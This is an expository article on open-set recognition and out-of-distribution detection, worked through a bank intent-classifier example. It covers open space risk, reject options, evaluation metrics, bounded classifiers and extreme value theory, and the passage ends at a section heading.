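# Open-set recognition and how far it carries over from images to short text requests

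## Known classes, unknown classes and the task of rejecting

Open-set recognition is the task of sorting inputs into known classes while rejecting inputs that belong to none of them. The system is trained on examples of the known classes and encounters unknown classes only once it is in use. The problem comes from computer vision, where Scheirer, de Rezende Rocha and colleagues (2013) first stated it formally in *Toward Open Set Recognition*. They distinguished two terms that the field had used loosely: classification, which means telling apart a given set of classes, and recognition, which means finding a few classes of interest in a much larger space of things that nobody has listed. For example, a program that helps biologists find one species of fish has to cope with every other object that might appear in front of the camera, and no one can collect examples of all of those.

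Software that answers typed requests has the same problem. It usually assigns each request to an intent, a category of what the user wants, and then runs the matching routine. Most users do not know which intents a system supports, so some of their requests will match none of them. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (2019) calls these requests out-of-scope and provides a test collection of 150 intents, plus requests that fit none of them. The best system in that paper caught only 66% of out-of-scope requests, even with many out-of-scope examples in training.

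### Why a closed-set classifier mislabels unknown inputs

Suppose a bank assistant has three intents, each with some example sentences: lost card, check balance and transfer money. A customer types "what is your mortgage rate?", which is a sensible question for a bank but matches none of the three.

The usual machinery works in steps. A neural network turns the sentence into a list of numbers, its feature vector x, and the space of all such lists is the feature space. For each intent k the classifier has a list of weights w_k and an offset b_k, which it learned from the examples. It multiplies the matching entries of w_k and x, adds up the products and adds the offset, which gives a raw score for that intent, the logit z_k. A function called softmax then turns the three logits into probabilities:

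p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + exp(z_3))

Suppose the mortgage question gets a logit of 0.5 for lost card, 2.5 for check balance and 0.2 for transfer money. The exponentials are 1.65, 12.18 and 1.22, which add up to 15.05. The probabilities are therefore 0.11, 0.81 and 0.08, so the assistant reads out the customer's balance.

A classifier of this kind is called a closed-set classifier because it must assign every input to one of the known classes. The three probabilities add up to 1 whatever the customer types, so none is left for "something else". Lowering all three logits by 4.5, to −4.0, −2.0 and −4.3, makes the evidence for every intent much weaker but leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it divides each exponential by the same factor. The figure of 0.81 therefore shows only that check balance fits better than the other two intents, not whether it fits at all.

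Distance from the training examples does not help a classifier reject an input either. If the offsets are zero, doubling every number in the feature vector doubles the logits to 1.0, 5.0 and 0.4, and the probability of check balance rises from 0.81 to 0.97. *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* (Mahdavi and Carvalho, 2021) describes the same effect in support vector machines, an older kind of classifier that separates classes with a plane. Confidence grows with distance from the plane, so an unknown input far from it gets a wrong label with very high confidence. In an illustration by Scheirer and colleagues, a plane separates dogs from frogs and birds, and everything on one side of it is labelled "dog", including a raccoon and a large amount of empty space.

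### Four neighbouring tasks

Several lines of research deal with inputs that a classifier should not label. They use overlapping terms but differ in their training data and in the output they require.

| Task | Training material | Inputs in use | Required output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification with a reject option | Labelled examples of known classes | Known classes, in the narrow sense of the task | A known class, or a refusal when confidence is low |
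| Anomaly detection | Examples of normal inputs as one group, sometimes with a few abnormal ones mixed in | Normal and abnormal inputs | Normal or abnormal |
| Open-set recognition | Labelled examples of known classes | Known and unknown classes | A known class, or "unknown" |
| Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection | Usually labelled examples of known classes, sometimes with extra outliers | Inputs from the training distribution and from others | A familiarity score, usually beside the known class |

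The reject option is the oldest of these. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces it to C.-K. Chow in 1957. Chow's rule, the optimal rule for deciding when to refuse, assigns a penalty of 1 to a wrong answer and a smaller penalty λ to a refusal. The expected penalty for answering with the most probable class is 1 minus its probability, so refusing is better whenever the top probability is below 1 − λ. With λ at 0.3, the assistant refuses below 0.7. If a customer types only "card money" and the class probabilities are 0.48, 0.10 and 0.42, the assistant correctly refuses. The mortgage question has a top probability of 0.81, so the assistant answers it.

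Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, name the two situations. Ambiguity rejection is for regions where the model cannot recover the right answer, for instance because two classes overlap, and more training data may not fix this. Novelty rejection is for inputs too unlike anything in the training set. They count both as forms of the reject option, whereas Geng, Huang and Chen (2018), in *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition*, confine the reject option to a closed world and treat unknown classes as a different problem. The narrower usage is more helpful for the bank because the two cases call for different replies. The reply to "card money" should be a clarifying question, while a mortgage enquiry should go to a person or get an honest "I can't help with that".

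Anomaly detection treats the normal inputs as a single whole, however many classes they contain (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021, *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*). An anomaly detector at the bank might flag the mortgage question, but it would not tell a lost-card request from a transfer request. Its training data may also include some abnormal cases, because the task often starts from unfiltered data (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021, *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*). One could add a classifier behind the detector, but Geng and colleagues report poor results from merging the known classes into one, because the merger discards the information that tells them apart.

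Open-set recognition and OOD detection are harder to tell apart. Yang and colleagues argue that they address the same problem in ordinary multi-class classification, and list three differences in practice. First, open-set experiments usually split one dataset, training on some classes and holding out the rest as unknowns, while OOD experiments take the unknowns from other datasets. Second, open-set work discourages extra training data because its theory bounds the risk from the known classes alone, while OOD work often trains on collected outliers. Third, OOD detection covers more kinds of learning task. By 2024, even the difference in experiments had faded in research on models trained jointly on images and text. Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, counted papers at leading venues that used such models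 and found none presented as open-set recognition. Researchers had adopted its split-dataset tests as a hard form of OOD detection.

Open-set recognition requires a system to classify inputs from known classes correctly and reject all others in a single decision. *OpenAUC* (2022) describes this with two functions. The first scores how unusual an input is and rejects it if the score is above a threshold, and the second assigns a known class to any input that passes. All unknown classes together form one extra class. A system with a good OOD score can still send customers to the wrong place if it chooses poorly among the known intents.

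### What changes, and how much

In OOD detection, the distribution can change in two ways between training and use. Let X be the inputs and Y their classes, with distribution P in training and P′ in use. In semantic shift, the classes change, P(Y) ≠ P′(Y), so requests with new intents arrive. In covariate shift, the inputs look different, P(X) ≠ P′(X), but the classes stay the same. For the bank assistant, "What is your mortgage rate?" is a semantic shift. If the training sentences were all neatly typed, "whats my balnce" is a covariate shift, and so is a balance request transcribed from speech.

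Semantic shift and covariate shift call for opposite treatment. *COOkeD* (2025), a paper on image detectors, counts an input with only covariate shift as known, since a classifier ought to cope with it. Yang and colleagues agree for most uses but allow exceptions such as medical images, where a cautious system should reject anything unlike its training data. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) instead assigns semantic shift to open-set recognition and covariate shift to OOD detection. The underlying difficulty is that a change in P(Y) also changes P(X), as Yang and colleagues point out. New intents come in new words, so a score that reacts to unusual words will also react to misspelled balance requests. An anomaly can also occur without any shift. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) observes that it may lie in a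 sparse part of the training distribution, as a rhyming balance request would if only one customer had ever sent one.

Unknown inputs also differ in how closely they resemble the known ones. "Raise my transfer limit" is a near unknown for the bank, and "who won the match last night?" is a far unknown. *COOkeD* describes near unknowns as having only a semantic shift and far unknowns as also having a covariate shift, which makes the far ones easier to spot.

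Test collections for intents contain both known and unknown classes. *Domain Adaptation in Intent Classification Systems* (2024) describes one that starts from 77 banking intents, supports 50 and holds back 27 similar ones as near unknowns. *Are Pretrained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?* (2021) supports 10 of the 15 banking intents in the 150-intent collection. Account balance and transfer are among the five unknowns, while the balance of a bill is supported, so a good system has to accept a question about what the customer owes on a bill and reject "how much is in my account?" That question is unknown only relative to the chosen list of supported intents, and the bank assistant uses a different list. Both source collections were still in use in 2026, for example in *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding* (2026).

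Scheirer and colleagues proposed a number for how open a problem is:

openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes / (testing classes + target classes))

Target classes are the ones the system has to identify. With 5 known classes out of 20, there are 5 training classes, 5 target classes and 20 testing classes. Twice the number of training classes, divided by the sum of the target and testing classes, is 10/25, or 0.4. Openness is 1 minus the square root of that fraction, which gives 0.37. A closed problem has an openness of 0. The square root makes openness rise more gradually; without it, the same problem would have an openness of 0.60.

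Geng and colleagues found that openness can be negative. With 3 target classes, 10 training classes and 15 testing classes, for example, the fraction is 20/18, which puts openness below zero. They replace the number of target classes with the number of training classes, which gives 0.11 for that case and leaves the 5-out-of-20 example unchanged. Any formula of this kind still counts classes and ignores how similar they are, so twelve unknown intents about cards give the same figure as twelve about football. For typed requests even the count is doubtful, since nobody can list the intents that the public might bring to a bank. If we assume there are 1,000, the three-intent assistant has an openness of 0.92, but that figure mostly reflects the guess.

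### Measuring rejection

Most detectors give each input a score and compare it with a threshold to decide whether to reject it. From here on, a higher score means a more familiar input, so the system rejects inputs that score below the threshold.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the probability that a random known input scores as more familiar than a random unknown one, so 100% is a perfect ordering and 50% is chance. FPR95, the false-positive rate at 95% acceptance, is the share of unknown inputs that pass when the threshold is set so that 95% of known inputs pass. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced an image detector called ODIN, defines both measures this way. FPR95 values are not always comparable across papers, because some authors treat the unknown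 inputs as the positives, which makes FPR95 a different quantity, as Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) point out in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*.

Macro-F1 measures the quality of the final decisions. For each class, precision is the share of inputs given that label that belong to the class, and recall is the share of the class's inputs that were given the label. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and macro-F1 is the unweighted average of F1 over the classes. For the bank, the average covers four classes, the three intents and "rejected", to which every unknown request belongs.

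The ten scores below are invented. Each is the highest softmax probability that the assistant assigns, and the mortgage question keeps its 0.81.

| Request | True class | Top intent | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| My card is gone | Lost card | Lost card | 0.99 |
| How much is in my account? | Check balance | Check balance | 0.98 |
| I left my card in a taxi | Lost card | Lost card | 0.97 |
| Balance please | Check balance | Check balance | 0.96 |
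| Send 50 pounds to Anna | Transfer money | Transfer money | 0.94 |
| Raise my transfer limit | Unknown | Transfer money | 0.92 |
| Move money to my savings | Transfer money | Transfer money | 0.90 |
| My card won't work abroad | Unknown | Lost card | 0.85 |
| What is your mortgage rate? | Unknown | Check balance | 0.81 |
| Who won the match last night? | Unknown | Check balance | 0.75 |

Six known and four unknown requests make 24 pairs, and only one is in the wrong order, because the known request to move money to savings scores below the unknown one about the transfer limit. AUROC is therefore 23/24, or 96%. Suppose the bank fixes the threshold in advance at 0.7, which looks reasonable. All ten requests are then accepted. The six known ones get the right intent, but the four unknown ones are also assigned to known intents, so F1 is 0.80 for lost card, 0.67 for check balance, 0.80 for transfer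 money and 0 for "rejected". Macro-F1 is 0.57. With a threshold of 0.87, the same scores give a macro-F1 of 0.91.

Leaving the extra class out of the average hides a system's failure to reject unknown inputs. The system that rejects nothing still averages 0.76 over the three intents alone. *OpenAUC* proves more generally that, under a mild condition, for any system there is another with the same known-class F-score that never rejects an unknown input.

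Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested the detector ODIN, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with one threshold that accepted 95% of the known images. The detector wrongly accepted 4% of the unknown images from tinyImageNet and 51% of the photographs of house numbers, although the AUROC for the house numbers was 90%. They object that standard practice allows a new threshold for every set of unknowns, whereas a system in use has to run on one.

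AUROC still has the advantage of not depending on a single threshold. *OpenAUC* argues that the best threshold depends on the proportion of unknown inputs, which designers do not know at training time, so a measure tied to one threshold relies on a guess. Its proposed metric keeps AUROC's comparison of pairs but gives credit only if the known input is also assigned to the right class. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (2024) would "vigorously discourage" AUROC for open-set work because the measure ignores the choice among known classes. AUROC is useful for measuring how well scores are ordered, but it does not measure how many of the bank's customers will get the wrong answer.

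### Four views of how to recognise the unknown

Designers must set the threshold for rejection without examples of the unknown classes, and there are four views on what to use instead. The first limits each class to a bounded region of feature space around its training examples. This reduces open space risk, the share of the region labelled as known that lies far from any example. The second, used in OpenMax, applies the statistics of extreme values to the training examples furthest from the centre of their class to turn distance into a probability of being unknown. The third is that a good enough closed-set classifier already gives unknown inputs lower scores, so the way to improve rejection is to improve the classifier. The fourth defines the boundary by a description of the known classes. Miyai and colleagues adopt it for models such as CLIP, which match images to text and were trained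 on so much data that "unlike the training data" no longer distinguishes unknown inputs. For these models, an input is unknown if it matches none of the class names the user has supplied.

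## Limiting the region a classifier may claim as known

The argument for bounding each known class is that training examples cover little of feature space. The feature vectors of the bank assistant's training sentences occupy a few small regions. The examples show which intent is right near those vectors, but far from them no example confirms or contradicts a label, so the label depends on the kind of boundary the designer chose to fit, usually a plane. On this view, a classifier has no basis for assigning lost card or any other intent to a request that falls far from the examples, and should reject it.

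The boundary is also least stable far from the data. Scheirer and colleagues illustrate this with support vector machines (SVMs), which place the plane to leave the widest gap between two classes. One extra training example can tilt the plane. A 5-degree tilt moves it by about 0.09 units at a distance of 1 from the pivot and almost 9 units at a distance of 100. Two classifiers that agree on every training example can therefore disagree over most of feature space.

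This argument does not require guessing what the unknown classes look like. The bank does not have to foresee mortgage questions to know that its training data do not support an answer to them.

### From ideal risk to open space risk

Scheirer and colleagues turn the argument into an optimisation problem for one class of interest, such as lost card. They assume that an input either belongs to the class or does not, with no nested classes, which is a doubtful assumption for typed requests. Let f(x) be 1 where the classifier labels x as lost card and 0 elsewhere. Let L(x, y, f(x)) be the penalty for that decision when the true class is y, with no penalty for a correct label. If P(x, y) gives the probability of meeting input x with class y, the ideal risk is the average penalty over everything that could arrive:

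R_I(f) = ∫ L(x, y, f(x)) P(x, y)

This quantity cannot be minimised because P is not known for all possible inputs. The standard substitute is to minimise the empirical risk R_E, the penalty measured on the training examples, and to prefer smooth functions, because many functions fit the same examples equally well. The bank's training set has no mortgage questions, so R_E includes no penalty for mislabelling them.

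Designers do know where the training examples lie. In open space, the part of feature space far from those examples, there is no good reason to prefer one label to another. Scheirer and colleagues therefore apply the principle of indifference, which gives alternatives equal probability when nothing favours any of them. Every label, known or unknown, is then equally likely at every point of open space, so every unit of open space that a classifier assigns to lost card carries the same risk.

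One obstacle remains. Probabilities must add up to 1, and a constant density over an infinite space adds up to infinity. Scheirer and colleagues therefore take a large but finite ball S_o, which contains the training examples of the class and the open space O, and compare volumes inside it:

R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_{S_o} f(x) dx

Because f is 1 or 0, the numerator is the volume of open space that the classifier labels as lost card, and the denominator is the total volume it labels as lost card. The paper presents this ratio as only one possible definition. Others could account for how serious each error is or how frequent each class is, but they would need assumptions about unseen classes.

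To illustrate the ratio with a single feature, suppose the lost-card examples cover the interval from 1.5 to 4.5, the ball S_o runs from −10 to 10, and everything outside the examples' interval counts as open space.

| Rule for "lost card" | Length labelled as known | Part of it in open space | Open space risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| x > 1 | 9 | 6 | 6/9 = 0.67 |
| 1 < x < 5 | 4 | 1 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 1.5 ≤ x ≤ 4.5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

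All three rules accept every lost-card example. If the examples of the other intents lie below 1, all three also have an empirical risk of 0, and ordinary training has no reason to prefer one to another. Open-set recognition, as Scheirer and colleagues define it, means finding the function f that minimises both risks together:

R_O(f) + λ_r R_E(f)

The constant λ_r sets how much the training errors count. With λ_r at 1, the three totals are 0.67, 0.25 and 0. A smaller interval, from 2 to 4, would exclude a third of the lost-card examples if they are evenly spread. Counting that third as the empirical risk gives a total of 0.33, which is worse than the total for the interval from 1 to 5.

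However, the objective does not rule out memorisation. A rule that accepts only a tiny ball around each training example has no training errors and covers no open space, so it also scores 0, but it would reject almost every new request about a lost card. Minimising the two risks gives a useful classifier only if the designer also restricts the kinds of region that f can accept.

### The 1-vs-set machine

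Scheirer and colleagues begin with a linear SVM, which labels everything on one side of its plane as the class of interest. They enclose the training examples in a ball of radius r_y, enclose that in a larger ball of radius r_o, and count the shell between the two as open space. With d features, the open space risk of the half-space is approximately

1 − (r_y / r_o)^d

With two features and an outer ball ten times as wide as the inner one, the risk is 0.99. With 3,780 features, the size of one of the paper's image descriptions, an outer ball only 1% wider than the inner one gives a risk within 10⁻¹⁶ of 1. In spaces that large, the risk is almost the same for every half-space, so it cannot help choose among them.

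Their remedy, the 1-vs-set machine, adds a second plane parallel to the first and accepts only inputs in the slab between the two. Training starts with an ordinary linear SVM, which gives each example a score according to its position relative to the plane. The near plane starts at the SVM's own boundary and the far plane at the highest-scoring example of the class. The algorithm then moves each plane from one example's score to the next, searching for the position with the lowest combined risk. For this search the open space risk takes a simpler form, whose main part is

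w / e + e / w

where w is the width of the slab and e is the width that the examples of the class occupy. In the one-feature case e is 3, so a slab of width 3 scores 2.00, a slab of width 4 scores 2.08 and a slab of width 2 scores 2.17. The second fraction penalises slabs that are too narrow, which the original ratio does not. A last step widens or narrows the slab according to two settings, called pressures. Scheirer and colleagues leave these to the user, on the grounds that "only the user can predict the openness of the problem".

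A slab's second plane removes much of the wrongly claimed volume, but it bounds the region only when there is one feature. With more features, the slab extends without limit between its planes. Denzler, Rodner and colleagues raised this objection in *Beyond the closed-world assumption*. Scheirer and colleagues had argued that a slab's risk is zero because it takes up a vanishing share of a ball as the ball grows. That argument divides by the volume of the whole ball, whereas their definition of risk divides by the volume the classifier labels as known. Under that definition, a slab's risk approaches 1 as the ball grows. With two features and an outer ball ten times as wide as the inner one, at least about nine tenths of the slab's area within the outer ball lies in open space.

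Scheirer and colleagues tested the machine on objects and on faces. For objects, they trained on Caltech 256, a collection of photographs in 256 categories, and took the negative test images from ImageNet, a much larger collection. In the smaller test, each of 88 classes was the class of interest in turn. The classifier learned from 70 images of that class and 14 from each of five other classes, then had to find 30 images of the class among 435 negatives. The larger test used 212 classes, with 30 images to find among 6,330 negatives. Scheirer and colleagues compared F-measures (the F1 of the previous section) because accuracy is misleading when negatives far outnumber positives. For example, a classifier that finds 1 of 100 positives and rejects all 100,000 negatives is 99.9% accurate.

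The 1-vs-set machines achieved higher F-measures than ordinary linear SVMs, and the difference was statistically significant in all but one comparison. The binary version, which learns from the class of interest and some known negatives, also beat SVMs with curved boundaries in all but one comparison. In the most open setting, with only three negative classes in training (an openness of 82%), it made 8,129 fewer false positives than the linear SVM and 10,377 fewer than the SVM with curved boundaries over the whole series of tests.

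The face test used Labeled Faces in the Wild, a set of photographs of well-known people. Twelve people served as known classes, and up to 82 others appeared in the test as impostors. All the machines had similarly high F-measures with no impostors, but once there were impostors, the 1-vs-set machine was significantly better at every level of openness, from 24% to 52%. The face test is cleaner than the object test because the training data stayed the same and only the number of impostors changed. In the object test, the positives and negatives came from different collections, so a classifier could partly separate them by photographic style.

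Both tests support the advice to cut off the far side of a half-space. Scheirer and colleagues minimised a stand-in for open space risk "without ever explicitly computing it", so their results do not show whether a classifier with a lower open space risk makes fewer errors on unknown classes.

### Scores that fall with distance

A slab limits a class in only one direction. To limit it in every direction, the class score must fall whichever way an input moves away from the training examples. Such a score is called an abating function. *Probability Models for Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Jain and Boult, 2014) uses this property in its compact abating probability (CAP) model, where the probability of belonging to a class decreases as a point moves from known data into open space. Geng and colleagues point out that a threshold on such a probability labels only a region of finite volume as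 known. The 2014 paper also combines the model with Weibull calibration of SVM scores, though Mahdavi and Carvalho note that the calibration does not itself bound the region.

*Towards Open World Recognition* (Bendale and Boult, 2014) extends the result and defines open space as the part of S_o that lies outside every ball of radius r around a training example. Its first theorem states that, for any level of open space risk, including zero, there is a threshold that keeps the risk of a weighted sum of CAP models, with weights between 0 and 1, at or below that level. Each model in the sum can be given a threshold high enough that it accepts only points close to the training data, and set to zero everywhere else. The sum is then positive only where at least one model is positive. That region is a finite union of bounded regions, so it is bounded too.

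They apply this to a classifier that assigns each image to the class with the nearest mean. Their version, Nearest Non-Outlier, gives class i the score

f_i(x) = (1 / V) × (1 − distance(x, μ_i) / τ)

where μ_i is the class mean, τ is a radius and V is the volume of a ball with that radius. The system rejects an input if no class gives it a positive score. In the one-feature case, with a mean of 3 and τ at 2, V is the length of the interval from 1 to 5, which is 4. The score is 0.25 at the mean, 0.06 at 4.5 and 0 at 5, and it is negative beyond that. The classifier accepts the interval from 1 to 5. Reducing τ to 1.5 gives the tight interval from 1.5 to 4.5.

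Many common ways of rejecting inputs do not meet the theorem's condition. Bendale and Boult list thresholds on softmax probabilities, rejection of inputs close to the plane of a linear SVM, and thresholding layers inside a neural network. Softmax thresholds fail because softmax confidence can rise with distance from the training examples, as in the bank example.

"Towards Open World Recognition" tested Nearest Non-Outlier on the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet 2010 competition, treating half of them as unknown. The method improved on the ordinary nearest-mean classifier by almost 74%. Much of that gain was inevitable, since the ordinary classifier cannot reject anything and gets every unknown image wrong. A fairer comparison is with the same classifier plus a threshold on its softmax probability. In a smaller test with 100 unknown classes, that version did about as badly as the classifier without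 rejection and significantly worse than Nearest Non-Outlier.

The theorem guarantees that a suitable threshold τ exists but doesn't show how to choose a useful one. Bendale and Boult caution that a classifier at the zero-risk threshold may have "minimal or no generalization ability", as may one that accepts only tiny balls around the training examples. In their experiments, they set τ by treating some training classes as unknown and maximising F1. Changing τ by 20% had only a small effect on the results.

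### When an SVM has a bounded region

SVMs can also have curved boundaries. The commonest kind uses a radial basis function (RBF), a measure of similarity that shrinks towards zero with distance. The score of an input x is

f(x) = Σ y_i α_i K(x_i, x) + b, with K(x_i, x) = exp(−γ ‖x_i − x‖²)

Here y_i is +1 for training examples of the class and −1 for the others, α_i is a learned weight, γ sets how quickly similarity fades, and b is a constant called the bias. The classifier accepts x if the score is positive. Far from all the training examples, every K is nearly zero, so the score is nearly b. Mendes Júnior, Boult and colleagues (2016), in *Open-Set Support Vector Machines*, derive from this that b must be negative for the accepted region to be bounded.

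Suppose a simplified classifier for lost cards gives an input x the score 2 exp(−(x − 3)²) + b. With b at −0.5, the score is positive for x between about 1.8 and 4.2 and negative everywhere else. With b at +0.1, it is positive everywhere, so even an input at 1,000 counts as a lost card, with a score of 0.1.

Ordinary training often satisfies the condition without enforcing it. Mendes Júnior and colleagues trained RBF classifiers on 22 data sets and checked the sign of b. On average, b was negative in 98.5% of cases when each classifier separated one class from all the others, and in 50.3% when it separated one class from a single other class. They explain that examples from many other classes tend to surround the class of interest. With only two classes, at least one must have an unbounded region, because if the first is bounded, the second takes everything else.

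Even if 98.5% of classifiers have a negative bias, a system with many classes may still have an unbounded known region, because one unbounded class is enough. If each of twelve classifiers had an independent 1.5% chance of a non-negative bias, about one system in six would contain an unbounded class. Mendes Júnior and colleagues prevent this by adding a term λb to the quantity that training minimises, so that a large enough λ pushes the bias b below zero.

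In trials with 3, 6, 9 and 12 known classes, their method ranked first on most measures. Two methods that use extreme value statistics followed closely, and one of them, PISVM, does not guarantee a bounded region. Boundedness therefore cannot be the main reason some of these methods reject unknown inputs better than others, and a bounded region can still be far too large.

### Which space, and which distance

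The ratio that defines open space risk depends on how the designer measures the inputs. Cubing the single feature x, for example, keeps the inputs in the same order, and each rule below still accepts the same inputs as before. The lost-card examples now run from 3.375 to 91.125 and the ball from −1,000 to 1,000. The last two rules are new, and both accept every lost-card example.

| Rule, in terms of x | Risk measured in x | Risk measured in x³ |
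|---|---|---|
| x > 1 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| 1 < x < 5 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| 0.9 < x < 4.5 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| 1.5 < x < 5 | 0.14 | 0.28 |

The small change in the second row, from 0.25 to 0.29, might not matter, but the last two rows change places, which is more serious. The interval from 1.5 to 5 is slightly safer than the interval from 0.9 to 4.5 when risk is measured in x, but nine times as risky when it is measured in x³. A designer who minimises open space risk would therefore choose a different classifier depending on the units, even though the choice of units changes nothing about the customers or their requests.

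When they replace equal probability with equal volume, Scheirer and colleagues cite a paper by the philosopher Nicholas Shackel on Bertrand's paradox, an old problem for the principle of indifference. In the paradox, the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of the inscribed equilateral triangle is 1/2, 1/3 or 1/4, depending on which quantity one assumes to be evenly spread. Likewise, "all points in open space are equally likely" has no definite meaning until someone has chosen the coordinates.

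An open space risk of exactly zero is more robust to a change of coordinates. If a classifier claims no open space in x, it also claims none in x³, as long as the designer carries the same open space over. Bendale and Boult's definition does not meet this condition, because balls of a fixed radius cover different inputs after the change.

The radius r is also a free choice, and it affects the risk. If examples fill the interval from 1.5 to 4.5 and r is 0.5, every point from 1 to 5 is within r of an example, so the rule with a risk of 0.25 now has a risk of 0. If there are only four examples, at 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5, and r is 0.25, half of even the tight interval is open space. *Towards Robust Pattern Recognition* (2020), a review of the field, gives the main difficulty of the theory as defining open space and finding a risk term that a computer can evaluate.

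### The reply that risk belongs in feature space

The natural defence is that designers deliberately choose a feature space in which inputs of the same class lie close together, and measure open space there. Bendale and Boult, for example, learn a linear transformation from labelled images and then compute distances in the transformed space. A linear transformation that loses no information multiplies all volumes by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio, so the problem with x³ does not arise.

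The second theorem also covers linear transformations that reduce the number of dimensions. If the open space risk is zero in the smaller space, it is also zero in the original one. This condition is demanding because a point in the smaller space counts as open if any open-space point maps to it. When the risk in the smaller space is above zero, the risk in the original space may grow exponentially with the number of dimensions lost.

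Neural networks are not linear, so this theorem does not cover them. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015), the paper that introduced OpenMax, concludes that nothing in the theory or practice of deep networks satisfies the formal definition of Scheirer and colleagues, even with a threshold on the probabilities. Later work has mostly redefined the problem by moving the calculation inside the network. OpenMax scores the activation vector with a function that falls with distance. Other designs replace softmax with a separate sigmoid for each class, so the class probabilities need not add up to 1, and treat the outputs as an abating function in the space of the last hidden layer. A sigmoid applied to a linear score falls in one direction only, so these designs still need a measure of distance to bound the region on every side.

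Measuring open space risk in a network's feature space makes it easier to compute but weakens the guarantee, which then applies to feature vectors rather than inputs. Deep networks commonly use a function called ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. Suppose a network turns an input x into the feature max(0, x), and its known region is the interval from −0.5 to 0.5 in that feature. The region is bounded, but it accepts every x below 0.5, however far below. Something comparable happens with real images: *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* describes "fooling" images, which look nothing like a class but still get a high probability for it.

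The feature space may also contain information about the classes that a test treats as unknown. Mendes Júnior and colleagues guarded against this for ImageNet by taking features from a network trained on 1,000 classes that did not appear in the test. For CIFAR-10 and for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they used networks trained on all ten classes, including those they later presented as unknown. Such a network has already learned to separate those classes from the rest, so they are easier to reject than classes that are new to it.

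### Unknown inputs inside the known region

Open space risk counts volume, while a bank cares about how many customers get the wrong answer. If u(x) is the density of unknown requests at each point, the share of them that the classifier accepts is

∫ f(x) u(x) dx

Scheirer and colleagues' ratio treats u as constant in open space and ignores it close to the training examples. On the lost-card feature, three unknown requests from the bank's list have the values 4 ("My card won't work abroad"), 7 ("what is your mortgage rate?") and 9 ("who won the match last night?"). The rule x > 1 accepts all three. The interval from 1.5 to 4.5 has zero open space risk but still accepts the first, because a customer whose card fails abroad uses much the same words as one who has lost a card.

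Scheirer and colleagues define open space using only distance from the training examples, which makes their definition usable but unable to detect an unknown request among the known ones. Defining open space as everything outside the true region of the class would have caught this error, but they rejected that definition because it "just reduces the definition back to the problem of recognition": anyone who knew the true region would not need a classifier. Ending the interval at 3.9 would reject the customer whose card does not work abroad, but also every customer between 3.9 and 4.5 who has lost a card.

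## Turning distance into a probability of the unknown: extreme value theory and OpenMax

The methods described so far leave the position of a bounded region's edge to tuning. Users of the 1-vs-set machine choose its pressures, and Bendale and Boult found the radius of Nearest Non-Outlier by treating some training classes as unknown. Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest and smallest values in a sample, offers a way to set the edge from the known examples. It uses the few examples of a class that lie farthest from its centre. A new request that lies even farther out than those usually do probably doesn't belong to the class.

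### The extreme value theorem

The central limit theorem explains why averages of many independent values tend towards a bell curve, whatever the distribution of the individual values. Rudd, Jain and colleagues (2015) point out in *The Extreme Value Machine* that the extreme value theorem is the counterpart for the largest value.

Let X_1, ..., X_n be independent draws from one distribution, and let M_n be the largest of them. Suppose there are constants a_n and b_n > 0 for which the rescaled maximum (M_n − a_n) / b_n approaches a limiting distribution G as n grows, and G does not put all its probability on a single point. Then G must have the form

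G(z) = exp(−[1 + ξ(z − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ))

wherever the square bracket is positive. Vignotto and Engelke (2018), in *Extreme Value Theory for Open Set Classification*, state the theorem this way. The numbers μ and σ set the location and scale, and the shape ξ separates three families. A positive ξ gives the Fréchet family, for values with a heavy upper tail. In the limit where ξ is 0, the formula gives the Gumbel family, which covers the maxima of normally distributed values. A negative ξ gives the reversed Weibull family, which has a finite upper limit.

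Suppose the distances of lost-card requests from their class mean are spread evenly between 0 and 10. The largest of 100 such distances is below 9.9 with probability 0.99^100, or 0.366. The reversed Weibull limit gives exp(−1), or 0.368.

For minima, one applies the theorem to the negated values, which turns the reversed Weibull into the ordinary Weibull distribution. *The Rendezvous Between Extreme Value Theory and Next-generation Networks* (2024) gives the usual rule for recognition scores, which is to use a reversed Weibull if the scores have an upper limit and a Weibull if they have a lower one. The rule has exceptions, because the extremes of some bounded distributions follow the Gumbel family.

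Extreme value theory gives weaker support for fitting a Weibull to the largest distances from a class mean than papers on OpenMax suggest. It leads to a Weibull only if the distances have a finite upper limit, and logits have no fixed maximum. The lower limit of zero does not affect the largest distances. If the logits of a class were normally distributed, the largest distances would follow the Gumbel family. The Weibull is therefore better understood here as a flexible curve that fits many tails than as a consequence of the theory.

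A second gap is that the theorem describes the maximum of a large sample, so a direct test of it would need many samples and one maximum from each. When software fits a curve to the 20 largest values of a single sample, a companion theorem applies instead: values above a high threshold approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution. Vignotto and Engelke make this objection to Rudd and colleagues' classifier, and it applies equally to OpenMax.

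### From recognition scores to class boundaries

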